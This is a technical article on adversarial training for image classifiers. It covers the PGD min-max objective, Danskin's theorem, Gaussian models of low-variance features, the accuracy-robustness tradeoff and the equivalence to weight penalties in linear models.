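# Why adversarial training produces robust classifiers when standard training does not

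## How adversarial training works and what has to be explained

Adversarial training trains a classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change its answer. A classifier is a function, usually a neural network, that takes an input such as a photograph and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the most probable class. Standard training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss on a set of labelled examples. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows large as the probability approaches zero. Networks trained this way do very well on new photographs of the same kind, but very badly on photographs altered to raise the loss.

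The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Each value runs from 0 to 255. If an attacker may change each value in a picture of a frog by at most 8 levels, or 8/255 (about 0.03) on a scale from 0 to 1, a person will still see the same frog, but the attacker can nearly always make a standard network classify it as something else. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. They call the set of allowed changes a norm ball, which contains every perturbation δ whose size, in a stated norm, is at most ε (epsilon). A limit on each value separately corresponds to the l-infinity norm, whose "ball" is a box, and a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change corresponds to the l2 norm.

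Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and a stated ε. The attack must be stated because any network looks robust against a weak one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its present form and compared it with standard training on CIFAR-10, using the same wide network architecture. Standard training gave 95.2% clean accuracy and 3.5% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, while adversarial training gave 87.3% and 45.8%.

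### The objective and the algorithm

Standard training minimises the expected loss E[L(θ, x, y)] over the weights θ, where x is an input and y its label. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the expectation:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer minimisation trains the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation. For a neural network, the inner problem can't be solved exactly with a practical amount of computation, because the loss has many local maxima inside the ball. Adversarial training therefore approximates the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack. For each batch of training inputs, the procedure runs as follows.

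1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ from within the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keep only the sign of each entry, and move each input value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project back into the ball: wherever a value now lies more than ε from its original, return it to exactly ε away.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
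5. Update the weights by an ordinary gradient step, computed at the perturbed input with the original label.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels each in a box of 8 levels. On MNIST, a set of grey handwritten digits, they used forty steps of 0.01 in a box of 0.3. Taking multiple steps matters, because the wide CIFAR-10 network scored 0.0% against PGD after training against a single large step. It also matters that the perturbations are computed anew each time an image comes up again, when the weights have changed and the attack starts from a new random point.

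A linear classifier with two inputs is simple enough to work through by hand. Let f(x) = x₁ + 4x₂, with the answer +1 when f is positive and −1 otherwise, and let the loss be log(1 + e^(−yf)), the two-class form of cross-entropy. The training point is x = (1, 0.3) with label +1, so f = 2.2 and the loss is 0.105. Take ε = 0.5, α = 0.4 and a random start of δ = (0.1, −0.2). At the shifted point (1.1, 0.1), f is 1.5 and the loss is 0.201. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is (−0.182, −0.730). Both entries are negative, so the step subtracts 0.4 from each entry of δ and gives (−0.3, −0.6). The second entry is now outside the box, so projection returns it to −0.5. The perturbed input is then (0.7, −0.2), where f = −0.1, so the classifier is wrong and the loss has risen to 0.744. One more step reaches the corner δ = (−0.5, −0.5), where f = −0.3. Because the classifier is linear,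 this corner is the point in the box with the highest loss.

For this loss, a gradient step on a point with label +1 adds a positive multiple of the input to the weights. A step at the clean point (1, 0.3) therefore raises both weights, while a step at the worst point (0.5, −0.2) raises the first and lowers the second. The second weight falls because the attacker can reverse the sign of the second input, since 0.3 is less than ε, but can only shrink the first. Adversarial training thus reduces the weight on an input where standard training would have increased it. Much of the debate about why adversarial training works is about whether something similar happens in deep networks.

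### Why the update uses the gradient at the perturbed point

Step 5 treats δ as a constant, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, a 1967 result in optimisation, justifies this. The theorem concerns φ(θ), the maximum of g(θ, δ) over a compact set of δ, where the gradient of g in θ is continuous in both arguments. If a single δ attains the maximum, the gradient of φ equals the gradient of g with δ held fixed at that value. Near the current weights, the worst-case loss and the loss at the current worst perturbation therefore agree to first order, so a small step that lowers one to first order also lowers the other.

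The conditions do not fully hold in practice. Common networks contain units whose output has a kink, though training almost never lands on one. PGD also finds local peaks rather than the highest one. Mądry and colleagues answered that a local peak is the highest point of some smaller region, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. This argument is reasonable, but weaker than the theorem. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case in which a poor solution to the inner problem produces a gradient of zero, so training stalls.

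Ties cause a subtler problem. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that the gradient at any maximiser gives a direction of descent, but Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*. To see how the corollary can fail, take a made-up model with two weights, where two perturbations tie for worst and the gradients of their losses with respect to the weights are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step against the first gradient lowers the first loss but raises the second at a rate of 3, so the worst-case loss goes up however small the step. A step along (−1, 0) would have lowered both. Latorre and colleagues built a training method on the corrected reading of the theorem, and it gained robustness faster early in training on networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (a common rescaling of a layer's outputs). Plain PGD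 training still did better on the more usual networks, with kinked units and batch normalisation, and they reported that current theory could not explain why. Danskin's theorem motivates the update, but the main reason to use it is that the loss on perturbed training inputs falls steadily in practice.

### How close PGD comes to the worst point

Before 2017, many researchers expected the inner problem to be intractable and replaced the loss with a linear approximation. Mądry and colleagues examined the loss landscape directly by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points on five test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For any one image, the final losses were very similar, with no outliers, but the end points were far apart. The angles between them were close to 90 degrees, about what one would expect of randomly chosen points. So the ball contains many local maxima with nearly the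 same loss, and it hardly matters which one the attack finds. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved part of this for a two-layer network. If the network is wide enough and ε is small enough, PGD gets close to a local peak in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. Their proof covers networks with random weights, before any training, so it doesn't establish the same result for trained networks.

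Exact methods allow a more direct check on small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) determines whether an adversarial example exists for every MNIST test image. On a small network trained with PGD at ε = 0.1, the PGD attack produced an error rate of 9.03%, while the true worst-case rate was 9.74%. The gap was larger at ε = 0.4 on a network trained with a different robust method, where PGD found 39.22% and the true rate was 48.98%.

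Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used an exact solver to measure the distance from an image of a digit to the nearest input that a network assigns to a chosen wrong class. Over 35 cases, adversarial training raised the average distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. This is better evidence than any attack can supply, because it rules out gradient masking for that network, where the decision boundary has not moved and the gradients only mislead the attacker. But the network had fewer than a hundred hidden units, and the distance shrank in 7 of the 35 cases.

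For networks of useful size, the best available check on reported robustness is a stronger attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) combines four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Together they reduced the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Many other defences of the period lost twenty or thirty points in the same test. The network from Mądry's group lost only three, so its robustness still has to be explained.

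### Larger networks

Adversarial training also needs a network large enough to fit the examples the attack produces. Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny MNIST network, with a layer of two filters followed by a layer of four, and kept doubling its size. The smallest versions classified digits well after standard training, but after PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. As the networks grew, the worst-case loss fell. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary version of their network reached 79.4% clean and 43.7% robust accuracy with adversarial training. The version with layers ten times as wide reached 87.3% and 45.8%, so the extra width added about eight points of clean accuracy but only about two of robust accuracy.

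In their geometric explanation, a straight line may separate a set of points, but once each point becomes a box of allowed perturbations, the boundary may have to curve between the boxes. Size alone did not produce robustness, since the wide network with standard training had only 3.5% accuracy under attack.

### What the standard account leaves open

The usual explanation is that the network trains on the worst points of each ball, and if it classifies the worst point correctly, it classifies every other point in the ball correctly too.

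This follows logically only when the loss at the worst point is low. A cross-entropy below log 2, about 0.69, means that the correct label has more than half the probability, so the classifier must choose it. Above that level, the point with the highest loss may be classified correctly while a point with lower loss is misclassified. Suppose there are three classes. If the correct label has probability 0.40 and the other two have 0.30 each, the loss is 0.92 and the answer is right. If the correct label has 0.45 and a single rival has 0.55, the loss is only 0.80, but the answer is wrong. An attack that maximizes the loss can therefore miss a perturbation that causes an error. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that substituting a smooth loss for the error itself voids every guarantee of robustness. They are right about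 the guarantee, but the measured gains in robustness remain, and they are harder to explain without it.

Suppose, though, that the attack is perfect and the loss low. The account still describes only what successful training would achieve, and does not explain why standard training misses the same solution. On CIFAR-10 such a solution seems to exist. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that any two training images of different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, while two boxes of radius 0.031 can meet only across a gap of 0.062 or less. They then proved that whenever classes lie that far apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. (The proof assumes that one knows the full region each class occupies, which is the hard part of learning to classify, so it shows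 that the solution exists and not how to find it.)

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a partial answer. The standard loss rewards any feature of the input that predicts the label, whether or not an attacker could reverse it. But from this alone, we would expect some networks to be robust and others fragile. A robust accuracy of 3.5% suggests that standard training systematically produces fragile networks, and something about the data or the learning process must explain this bias. Theory has been slow to address the question, and *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) describes the robustness of very wide networks under standard training as still largely unexplored.

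The account also does not explain why robust networks lose clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks with standard networks of the same or a closely related architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 points. Even the most robust network on the list, with 75.28% robust accuracy, has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best standard network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes distributions on which some such loss is unavoidable: many weak features together predict the label very well, but an attacker can reverse all of them, so a robust classifier has to ignore them. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss on real images to the training methods, because the classes are well separated. Both could be right, because an accurate and robust class boundary can exist even if a network cannot learn it from 50,000 photographs.

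In practice, the objective constrains the network only inside small boxes around the training images. A new photograph of a frog differs from every training photograph by far more than 8 levels in many of its pixels, so both the photograph and the box around it lie outside all of those boxes. Classifying correctly throughout the training boxes therefore doesn't imply classifying correctly in the new one. Robustness still carries over to new images, but imperfectly. Yang and colleagues measured large gaps between training and test accuracy under attack for all three robust methods they studied. Explaining both the transfer and its shortfall requires describing what the network learns.

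Adversarial training can do more than widen a standard classifier's safety margins. Mądry and colleagues inspected their robust MNIST network and found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so the layer passed on copies of the image with pixels below some threshold set to zero. Small perturbations to pixels well below the threshold therefore had no effect. The network learned this thresholding without anyone designing it. When the researchers built the same filters into a network by hand and left out adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

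There are several explanations of what adversarial training changes. One is that perturbation makes low-variance directions useless to the classifier. Inputs of the same class differ little along these directions, so a small gap is enough to tell two classes apart, but a shift of size ε closes it. Another explanation treats adversarial training as an implicit penalty on the size of the weights or on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Some theorists hold that standard training leaves small impurities in the features a network learns, and that adversarial training removes them. Work on superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions, attributes the vulnerability to interference between features that share neurons, which adversarial training would reduce. The vulnerability may also come from directions the data never occupy, where standard training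 leaves the network's response arbitrary and adversarial training flattens it.

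## Two Gaussian classes and the effect of perturbation on low-variance directions

The low-variance explanation is easiest to examine in a model simple enough to solve on paper. Ilyas and colleagues analysed such a model alongside their experiments on photographs. It has two equally common classes of points, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, one centred at a vector μ and the other at −μ. Both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far points spread around their class's centre in each direction. The attacker can move any point by an l2 distance of up to ε.

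We can always rotate the axes so that the variation along each axis is independent of the others. Σ then reduces to a list of variances, one per axis, and most of the calculation splits into one-dimensional problems. We write σ for the variance along an axis, so a typical deviation from the centre is √σ.

### Why the standard boundary runs close to the class centres

Standard training in this model is maximum likelihood, which picks the centre and variances that make the training points most probable. With unlimited data, it recovers the true μ and Σ. The resulting classifier assigns a new point x to the class under which x is more probable, by taking the sign of w·x with w = Σ⁻¹μ. It has the lowest possible error rate on clean data, and its weight along each axis is the centre's coordinate divided by the variance.

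Dividing by the variance makes sense when nobody is tampering with the inputs. Suppose the two centres lie at +0.2 and −0.2 along some axis. A reading of 0.2 is strong evidence for the positive class if points typically deviate from their centre by 0.1, but almost no evidence if they typically deviate by 1. The Mahalanobis distance, √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)), takes this into account. Along a single axis, it is the number of standard deviations between x and the centre. The standard boundary is the set of points equally far from both centres in Mahalanobis distance.

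The attacker's budget, however, is measured in ordinary distance. A step of 0.2 covers two standard deviations along the narrow axis but only a fifth of one along the wide axis. The ordinary distance from a class centre to the boundary is w·μ/‖w‖. A narrow axis on which the centres are close together has a large weight, which adds much more to the denominator than to the numerator, so the boundary is close to the centres.

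Theorem 1 of Ilyas and colleagues puts a number on this mismatch between the two distances. It replaces the limit ε with a price: the attacker pays in proportion to the squared length of the perturbation, at a rate C. (The theorem as printed charges for the length itself, but the proof uses the square.) Up to a constant factor, the attack then raises the loss of the standard solution by the sum, over all directions, of

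1/(1 − 1/(Cσ))² − 1.

With C = 200, a direction of variance 1 contributes 0.01 to this sum and a direction of variance 0.01 contributes 3. If both directions had variance 0.505, the total variance would be the same, but together they would contribute only 0.04. For any given total variance, the damage is smallest when the variance is equal in every direction, which is the second half of the theorem.

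The formula does not contain μ, so Theorem 1 measures how improbable an attacker can make a point look under its own class, not how often the classifier is wrong.

### How the attack raises small variances

By Theorem 2, a learner trained on attacked points still learns the centre μ. Each variance it learns is larger than the true one, and the factor is largest where the true variance is small.

The derivation needs only one direction. Let v be a point's deviation from its class centre and s the variance that the learner currently believes in. The Gaussian loss is v²/(2s) plus a term that does not depend on the point, so the attacker gains by making the deviation longer. A multiplier λ sets the price of doing so, and its value is whatever makes perturbations the permitted size on average. The attacker chooses δ to maximise

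(v + δ)²/(2s) − λδ²/2.

Setting the derivative to zero gives (v + δ)/s = λδ, and therefore

v + δ = v/(1 − 1/(λs)).

The attack stretches every deviation by the same factor. The factor is close to 1 if s is large and becomes very large as s falls towards 1/λ. (At or below 1/λ the loss would grow at least as fast as the price and the attacker would push without limit, so a solution needs λs > 1.)

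The learner now fits the stretched data. Stretching moves points outward on both sides of the centre equally, so the centre stays where it was. The best-fitting variance is the variance of the stretched data, σ times the square of the stretching factor. But the factor itself depends on s, so the learned variance has to satisfy

s = σ/(1 − 1/(λs))².

Multiplying out turns this into (s − 1/λ)² = σs, a quadratic equation whose solution is

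s = σ/2 + 1/λ + √(σ/λ + σ²/4).

The other root lies below 1/λ, which the condition above rules out. If σ is close to zero, s is close to 1/λ, so 1/λ is a floor for all the learned variances. If σ is much larger than 1/λ, s is roughly σ + 2/λ, a proportionally small increase. The floor rises with the attacker's budget, and for small budgets it is proportional to the typical length of a perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues also used Danskin's theorem to show that training by gradient descent on the worst perturbations leads to this solution.

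*Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) reports a similar result for a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, where adversarial training does not change the mean but multiplies the variance by a factor greater than one.

### A worked example

Let μ = (1, 0.2), with variance 1 along the first axis (the wide direction) and 0.01 along the second (the narrow direction). The class centres are five times closer together along the narrow direction, but the standard deviation there is ten times smaller, so the narrow direction predicts the class better. Used alone, it gives 97.7% clean accuracy, compared with 84.1% for the wide direction.

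The standard weights are (1/1, 0.2/0.01) = (1, 20). The distance from a class centre to the boundary is 5/20.02, or about 0.25, although the centres are about 2 apart. An attacker with ε = 0.25 can therefore move a point from the centre of its class to the boundary.

With 1/λ set by hand to 0.25, the formula for adversarial training gives learned variances of 1.46 in the wide direction and 0.31 in the narrow one. The attack stretches deviations by a factor of 1.21 in the wide direction and 5.5 in the narrow one, which raises the narrow variance from 0.01 to about 0.31. The new weights are 1/1.46 ≈ 0.69 for the wide direction and 0.2/0.31 ≈ 0.66 for the narrow one, so the narrow direction's weight falls from twenty times that of the wide direction to slightly below it. The boundary is now 0.86 from each centre.

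The best attack on a linear classifier shifts w·x by ε‖w‖ towards the wrong side. The classifier's robust accuracy is therefore Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖)/√(wᵀΣw)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian lying below z. Setting ε = 0 gives clean accuracy.

| Classifier | Weights (wide, narrow) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (1, 20) | 98.7% | 49.9% | 1.2% |
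| Adversarially trained | (0.69, 0.66) | 88.2% | 80.0% | 69.1% |
| Wide direction only | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 77.3% | 69.1% |

The adversarially trained classifier still uses the narrow direction, and at ε = 0.25 it does better than a classifier that ignores that direction. At ε = 0.5 the two perform equally well, because under attack the narrow direction then hurts about as much as it helps.

By Theorem 3, adversarial training aligns the classifier's gradient more closely with the line between the class centres for the least favourable μ. The gradient of a linear classifier points in the direction of w, and in the example the angle between w and μ falls from 76 to 32 degrees. The theorem offers one reason why the gradients of robust image classifiers look more like recognisable parts of objects, a pattern researchers had noticed but not explained.

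### The same pattern when the attacker aims for errors

The attacker in Theorem 2 maximises the Gaussian loss by pushing every point away from the centre of its own class. This moves points on the far side of the centre further from the decision boundary, whereas a real attacker would push every point towards the other class. If the lower bound on the variances resulted from this unrealistic behaviour, we could learn little from the model about adversarial training of classifiers.

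The exact solution for classification error is also known, and it has the same form. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that for Gaussian classes under a norm-bounded attack, no classifier makes fewer errors than the best linear one. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restated the solution in terms of shifted class centres. The attacker moves each class centre towards the other by a vector z of length at most ε, chosen to minimise the Mahalanobis distance between the centres. The best classifier is then the standard one for the shifted classes, with weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z).

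In the worked example with ε = 0.25, the shift moves the centre from (1, 0.2) to about (0.84, 0.01). The attacker shifts the centre just far enough along the low-variance direction to make the classes almost coincide there, and uses the rest of the perturbation along the high-variance direction. The classifier's weight on a direction is the separation between the classes divided by the variance in that direction. The likelihood attack shrinks the weight by raising the variance, while the classification attack shrinks it by reducing the separation.

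The two solutions are nearly interchangeable. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the exact l2 solution as (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, which adds a constant τ to every variance. The constant is zero when ε is zero and grows with ε. In the example, τ is 0.19 at ε = 0.25, and the weights are (0.84, 0.98). This classifier has 89.0% clean accuracy and 80.1% robust accuracy, which is 0.1 points higher than the robust accuracy of the classifier from Theorem 2. At ε = 0.5, the best possible robust accuracy is 70.6%, 1.5 points higher than that of the classifier from Theorem 2. The likelihood loss is therefore a harmless simplification here, and both solutions can be described well as adding something to every variance.

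When τ is large compared with all the variances, the weights become proportional to μ. The classifier then assigns each point to the class with the nearer centre in Euclidean distance, regardless of the variances. As ε grows, adversarial training moves the boundary from the rule that accounts for the variances to this one.

Small networks seem to behave similarly, even when they are not constrained to be linear. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) trained two-layer networks to separate two Gaussian clouds in the plane. The standard network's boundary tilted along the low-variance direction. Training against a weak attack removed part of the tilt, and training against a stronger attack removed more. They offered the experiment as a sanity check on a conjecture, and one toy data set can hardly be more than that.

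Their conjecture builds on *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), in which Tanay and Griffin showed that tilting a boundary along a direction of very low variance can bring it as close to the data as one likes while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. Tanay and Griffin treat the tilt as an accident that brings no benefit, but in the Gaussian model the narrow direction raises clean accuracy from 84.1% to 98.7%. Adversarial training can remove the tilt from real networks without lowering accuracy if the tilt is accidental, but not if it is useful.

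### One strong feature and many weak ones

An l-infinity attacker, who may change every input value by up to ε, can exploit a different weakness. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a model in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

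When d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, a single weak feature predicts the label with 51.6% accuracy. The average of all d weak features has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.997% of the time. A standard classifier that uses this average is much more accurate than one that relies on the strong feature.

If the attacker changes every feature by ε = 0.08, the mean of each weak feature moves from 0.04y to −0.04y, and the average of the weak features has the wrong sign 99.997% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so the same change barely affects it, and a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

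Tsipras and colleagues analyzed a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss is zero once a point lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary. They proved that if η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, standard training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy at ε = 2η. Adversarial training sets the weights of all the weak features to zero, because the attack makes each of them point to the wrong class on average.

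They also looked for this pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label. Adversarial training at ε = 0.2 gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. When they ran standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, the resulting classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. On this task at least, adversarial training seems to help mostly by ignoring weakly correlated pixels.

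### Reach, separation and spread

One rule covers both models, even though the weak features in this one all have the same variance. For any direction in input space, let m be the distance along it from a class centre to the midpoint between the classes, √σ the standard deviation of each class along it, and r the furthest the attacker can move a point along it. For Gaussian classes, a classifier that uses only this direction has clean accuracy Φ(m/√σ) and robust accuracy Φ((m − r)/√σ).

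A direction is useful on clean data if m is large compared with the spread √σ, and the attacker can reverse it if the reach r is greater than m. Both can be true only if √σ is well below r. In this sense, a useful but non-robust feature always lies along a direction whose variance is low relative to the attacker's reach.

An l2 attacker has the same reach, ε, in every direction, so the narrow directions are those with small variance. In the worked example, the narrow direction has a spread of 0.1 and a separation of 0.2, and the attacker's reach is 0.25. An l-infinity attacker has a reach of ε along a single input axis but ε√d along the diagonal on which all d inputs change together. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the diagonal through the weak features has a spread of 1 and a separation of 0.04 × 100 = 4, and the attacker's reach is 0.08 × 100 = 8. As in the worked example, the separation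 exceeds the spread and the reach exceeds the separation, but here both ratios are larger.

An example from Dan and colleagues isolates the effect of the attacker's reach. It compares two problems in which the variance is 1 in every direction and each class centre is at distance 6 from the midpoint, so the best classifier makes fewer than one error in a hundred million on unperturbed data. In the first problem, the separation between the classes is spread evenly over all d inputs. In the second, it lies entirely in one input. Against an l-infinity attacker with ε = 6/√d, no classifier does better than guessing on the first problem, but the attack makes almost no difference on the second when d is large.

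Low variance alone doesn't make a direction fragile. If we swap the two coordinates of μ in the worked example, the centres are at ±1 along the narrow direction and ±0.2 along the wide one. The standard weights become (0.2, 100), so the narrow direction still dominates, but the boundary is now one unit from each centre and the classifier gets almost every point right even at ε = 0.5. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) uses data of this kind, two flat clouds lying face to face, which statisticians call parallel pancakes. Projecting such data onto the narrow direction makes the classifier more robust.

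*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) studies the extreme case, in which the centres differ only along the directions of smallest variance, and finds that linear classifiers are again optimal. Kumano's formula implies that the standard classifier is then already as robust as any other. The variances along these directions are all equal, so adding τ to them rescales the weights without moving the boundary.

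Perturbation makes a low-variance direction useless only when the classes are also close together along it, relative to how far the attacker can move an input. Standard training finds many such directions because it selects directions by the ratio of separation to spread, regardless of how large the separation is.

### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

In the worked example, gaining robustness lowers clean accuracy by about ten points. More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes that the learner knows the two distributions exactly. A more flexible classifier wouldn't help either, because the linear one is optimal among all classifiers.

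Tsipras and colleagues proved a sharper result for their own model, where a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) at ε = 2η. For p = 0.95 this bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

Clean and robust accuracy conflict because some clean inputs look exactly like some attacked inputs. Consider an input whose strong feature is positive and whose weak features are negative on average. On clean data, this almost always means that the label is −1 and the strong feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. Under attack, it usually means that the label is +1, the attacker has reversed the weak features, and the strong feature is right, which it is 95% of the time. The classifier must give both inputs the same label, so relying on the weak features gains one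 point of clean accuracy for every nineteen points of robust accuracy lost.

Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy on photographs. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues obtained 92.2% clean accuracy with standard training, and with adversarial training 89.6% at ε = 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. Compared with purely adversarial training at 8/255, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images raised clean accuracy by five points but lowered robust accuracy by four. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, however, the adversarially trained network was as accurate on clean digits as the standard one, so adversarial training doesn't always reduce clean accuracy.

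In the Gaussian model, we know the exact conditions under which robustness does not reduce standard accuracy. For l2 attacks, the condition in Kumano's analysis is that all the directions in which the classes differ have the same variance. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives the condition for l-infinity attacks. Every input that the standard classifier uses must separate the classes by the same amount, that amount must be at least ε, and no unused input may separate them by more. Real data would satisfy either condition only by coincidence, so robustness normally reduces standard accuracy at least somewhat for Gaussian classes.

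The loss of clean accuracy can still be tiny. In the worked example with ε = 0.01, the optimal robust weights are about (1, 19) instead of (1, 20), and clean accuracy remains 98.7%. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved a similar result for a much wider range of distributions than Gaussians. If the classifier may take any shape, the most robust boundary lies within a constant times ε of the most accurate boundary when the most accurate boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε when it has corners.

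Morris and colleagues present their theorem as the complement to earlier results about simple classifiers, and they include the result by Tsipras and colleagues among these. That description is too narrow, because the bound of 19δ holds for every classifier. The two results are still compatible. The constant in the theorem of Morris and colleagues depends on the distribution, and a budget of 0.08 per input is small on the scale of the inputs but twice the separation of the weak features. Their theorem also assumes smoothly varying densities, and a feature that only takes the values +1 and −1 has no such density.

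The guarantee is of little use for photographs. Its finite-data version requires a number of samples that grows as ε^(−Cd), where d is the input dimension and C is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, that number has thousands of digits.

Ilyas and colleagues did not think robustness must reduce accuracy. They describe a dataset that has the same kind of non-robust feature but still allows a classifier to be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Many classifiers are perfectly accurate on this data, but training with any standard loss produces a fragile one, and only adversarial training finds the robust one. CIFAR-10 may be closer to this case than to the Gaussian model, because two Gaussian classes always overlap, whereas Yang and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 classes are separated by much more than an attacker can perturb an image. The Gaussian model explains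 well why standard training favors fragile directions, but it is a much weaker explanation of why robust image networks lose accuracy.

### Other simplifications

In Theorem 2, Ilyas and colleagues solve a slightly different problem from the one they start with. The original problem limits every perturbation to a length of at most ε. Their version gives the attacker one stretching factor per direction and fixes only the average squared length. In the worked example, the root-mean-square length is about 0.50, but a point at its class centre doesn't move, and a point two standard deviations out along the narrow direction moves by 0.9.

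They argue that the difference vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, because the length of a random Gaussian vector hardly varies when it has many components. This argument requires many directions to share the budget. With only two, the narrow direction accounts for 83% of the average squared length, so the lengths vary a lot. With thousands of narrow directions, the approximation should be good. The exact solution for classification errors doesn't need the approximation, and gives nearly the same weights even in two dimensions.

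The theorem also covers only values of ε below some threshold, which the proof shows to exist but does not calculate. The formula still applies to the example, because it is valid as long as λs exceeds 1 in every direction, and here λs is 5.8 in one direction and 1.2 in the other.

A more serious limitation is that the features are fixed. The learner chooses only how much weight to give each direction, so adversarial training can only reduce the weight on those that the attacker can reverse. A deep network computes its own nonlinear features from the pixels. It could respond to the attack by giving less weight to the features it has, as the Gaussian learner does, or by building different ones that standard training would never have found. The thresholding filters that Mądry and colleagues discovered in their MNIST network are an example of the second response. They cancel small changes to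 dark pixels, which a linear classifier can do only by ignoring those pixels.

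## Adversarial training of linear models as a penalty on the weights

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the worst perturbation without a search, whatever the distribution of the data. The formula turns adversarial training into ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights. The idea that adversarial training also acts as a penalty in deep networks comes from this result.

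Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b, with labels y of +1 and −1. The signed score yf(x) is positive when the classifier is right, and the loss ℓ falls as the signed score grows. A perturbation δ changes the signed score by y(w·δ). With an l2 budget, the most damaging δ has length ε and points directly against yw. It lowers the signed score by ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weights. With an l-infinity budget, the attacker moves every input by ε in whichever direction lowers the signed score, which then falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Both are examples of a dual norm, written ‖w‖\*, which is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of size one. The worst-case loss is therefore

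max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(yf(x + δ)) = ℓ(yf(x) − ε‖w‖\*).

The classifier x₁ + 4x₂ from the PGD example has ‖w‖₁ = 5. With ε = 0.5, the formula subtracts 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 from its score, lowering it from 2.2 to −0.3, the same value PGD reached at the corner of the box. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the formula for logistic regression under l-infinity attacks. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved a general version for convex losses that covers regression and classification.

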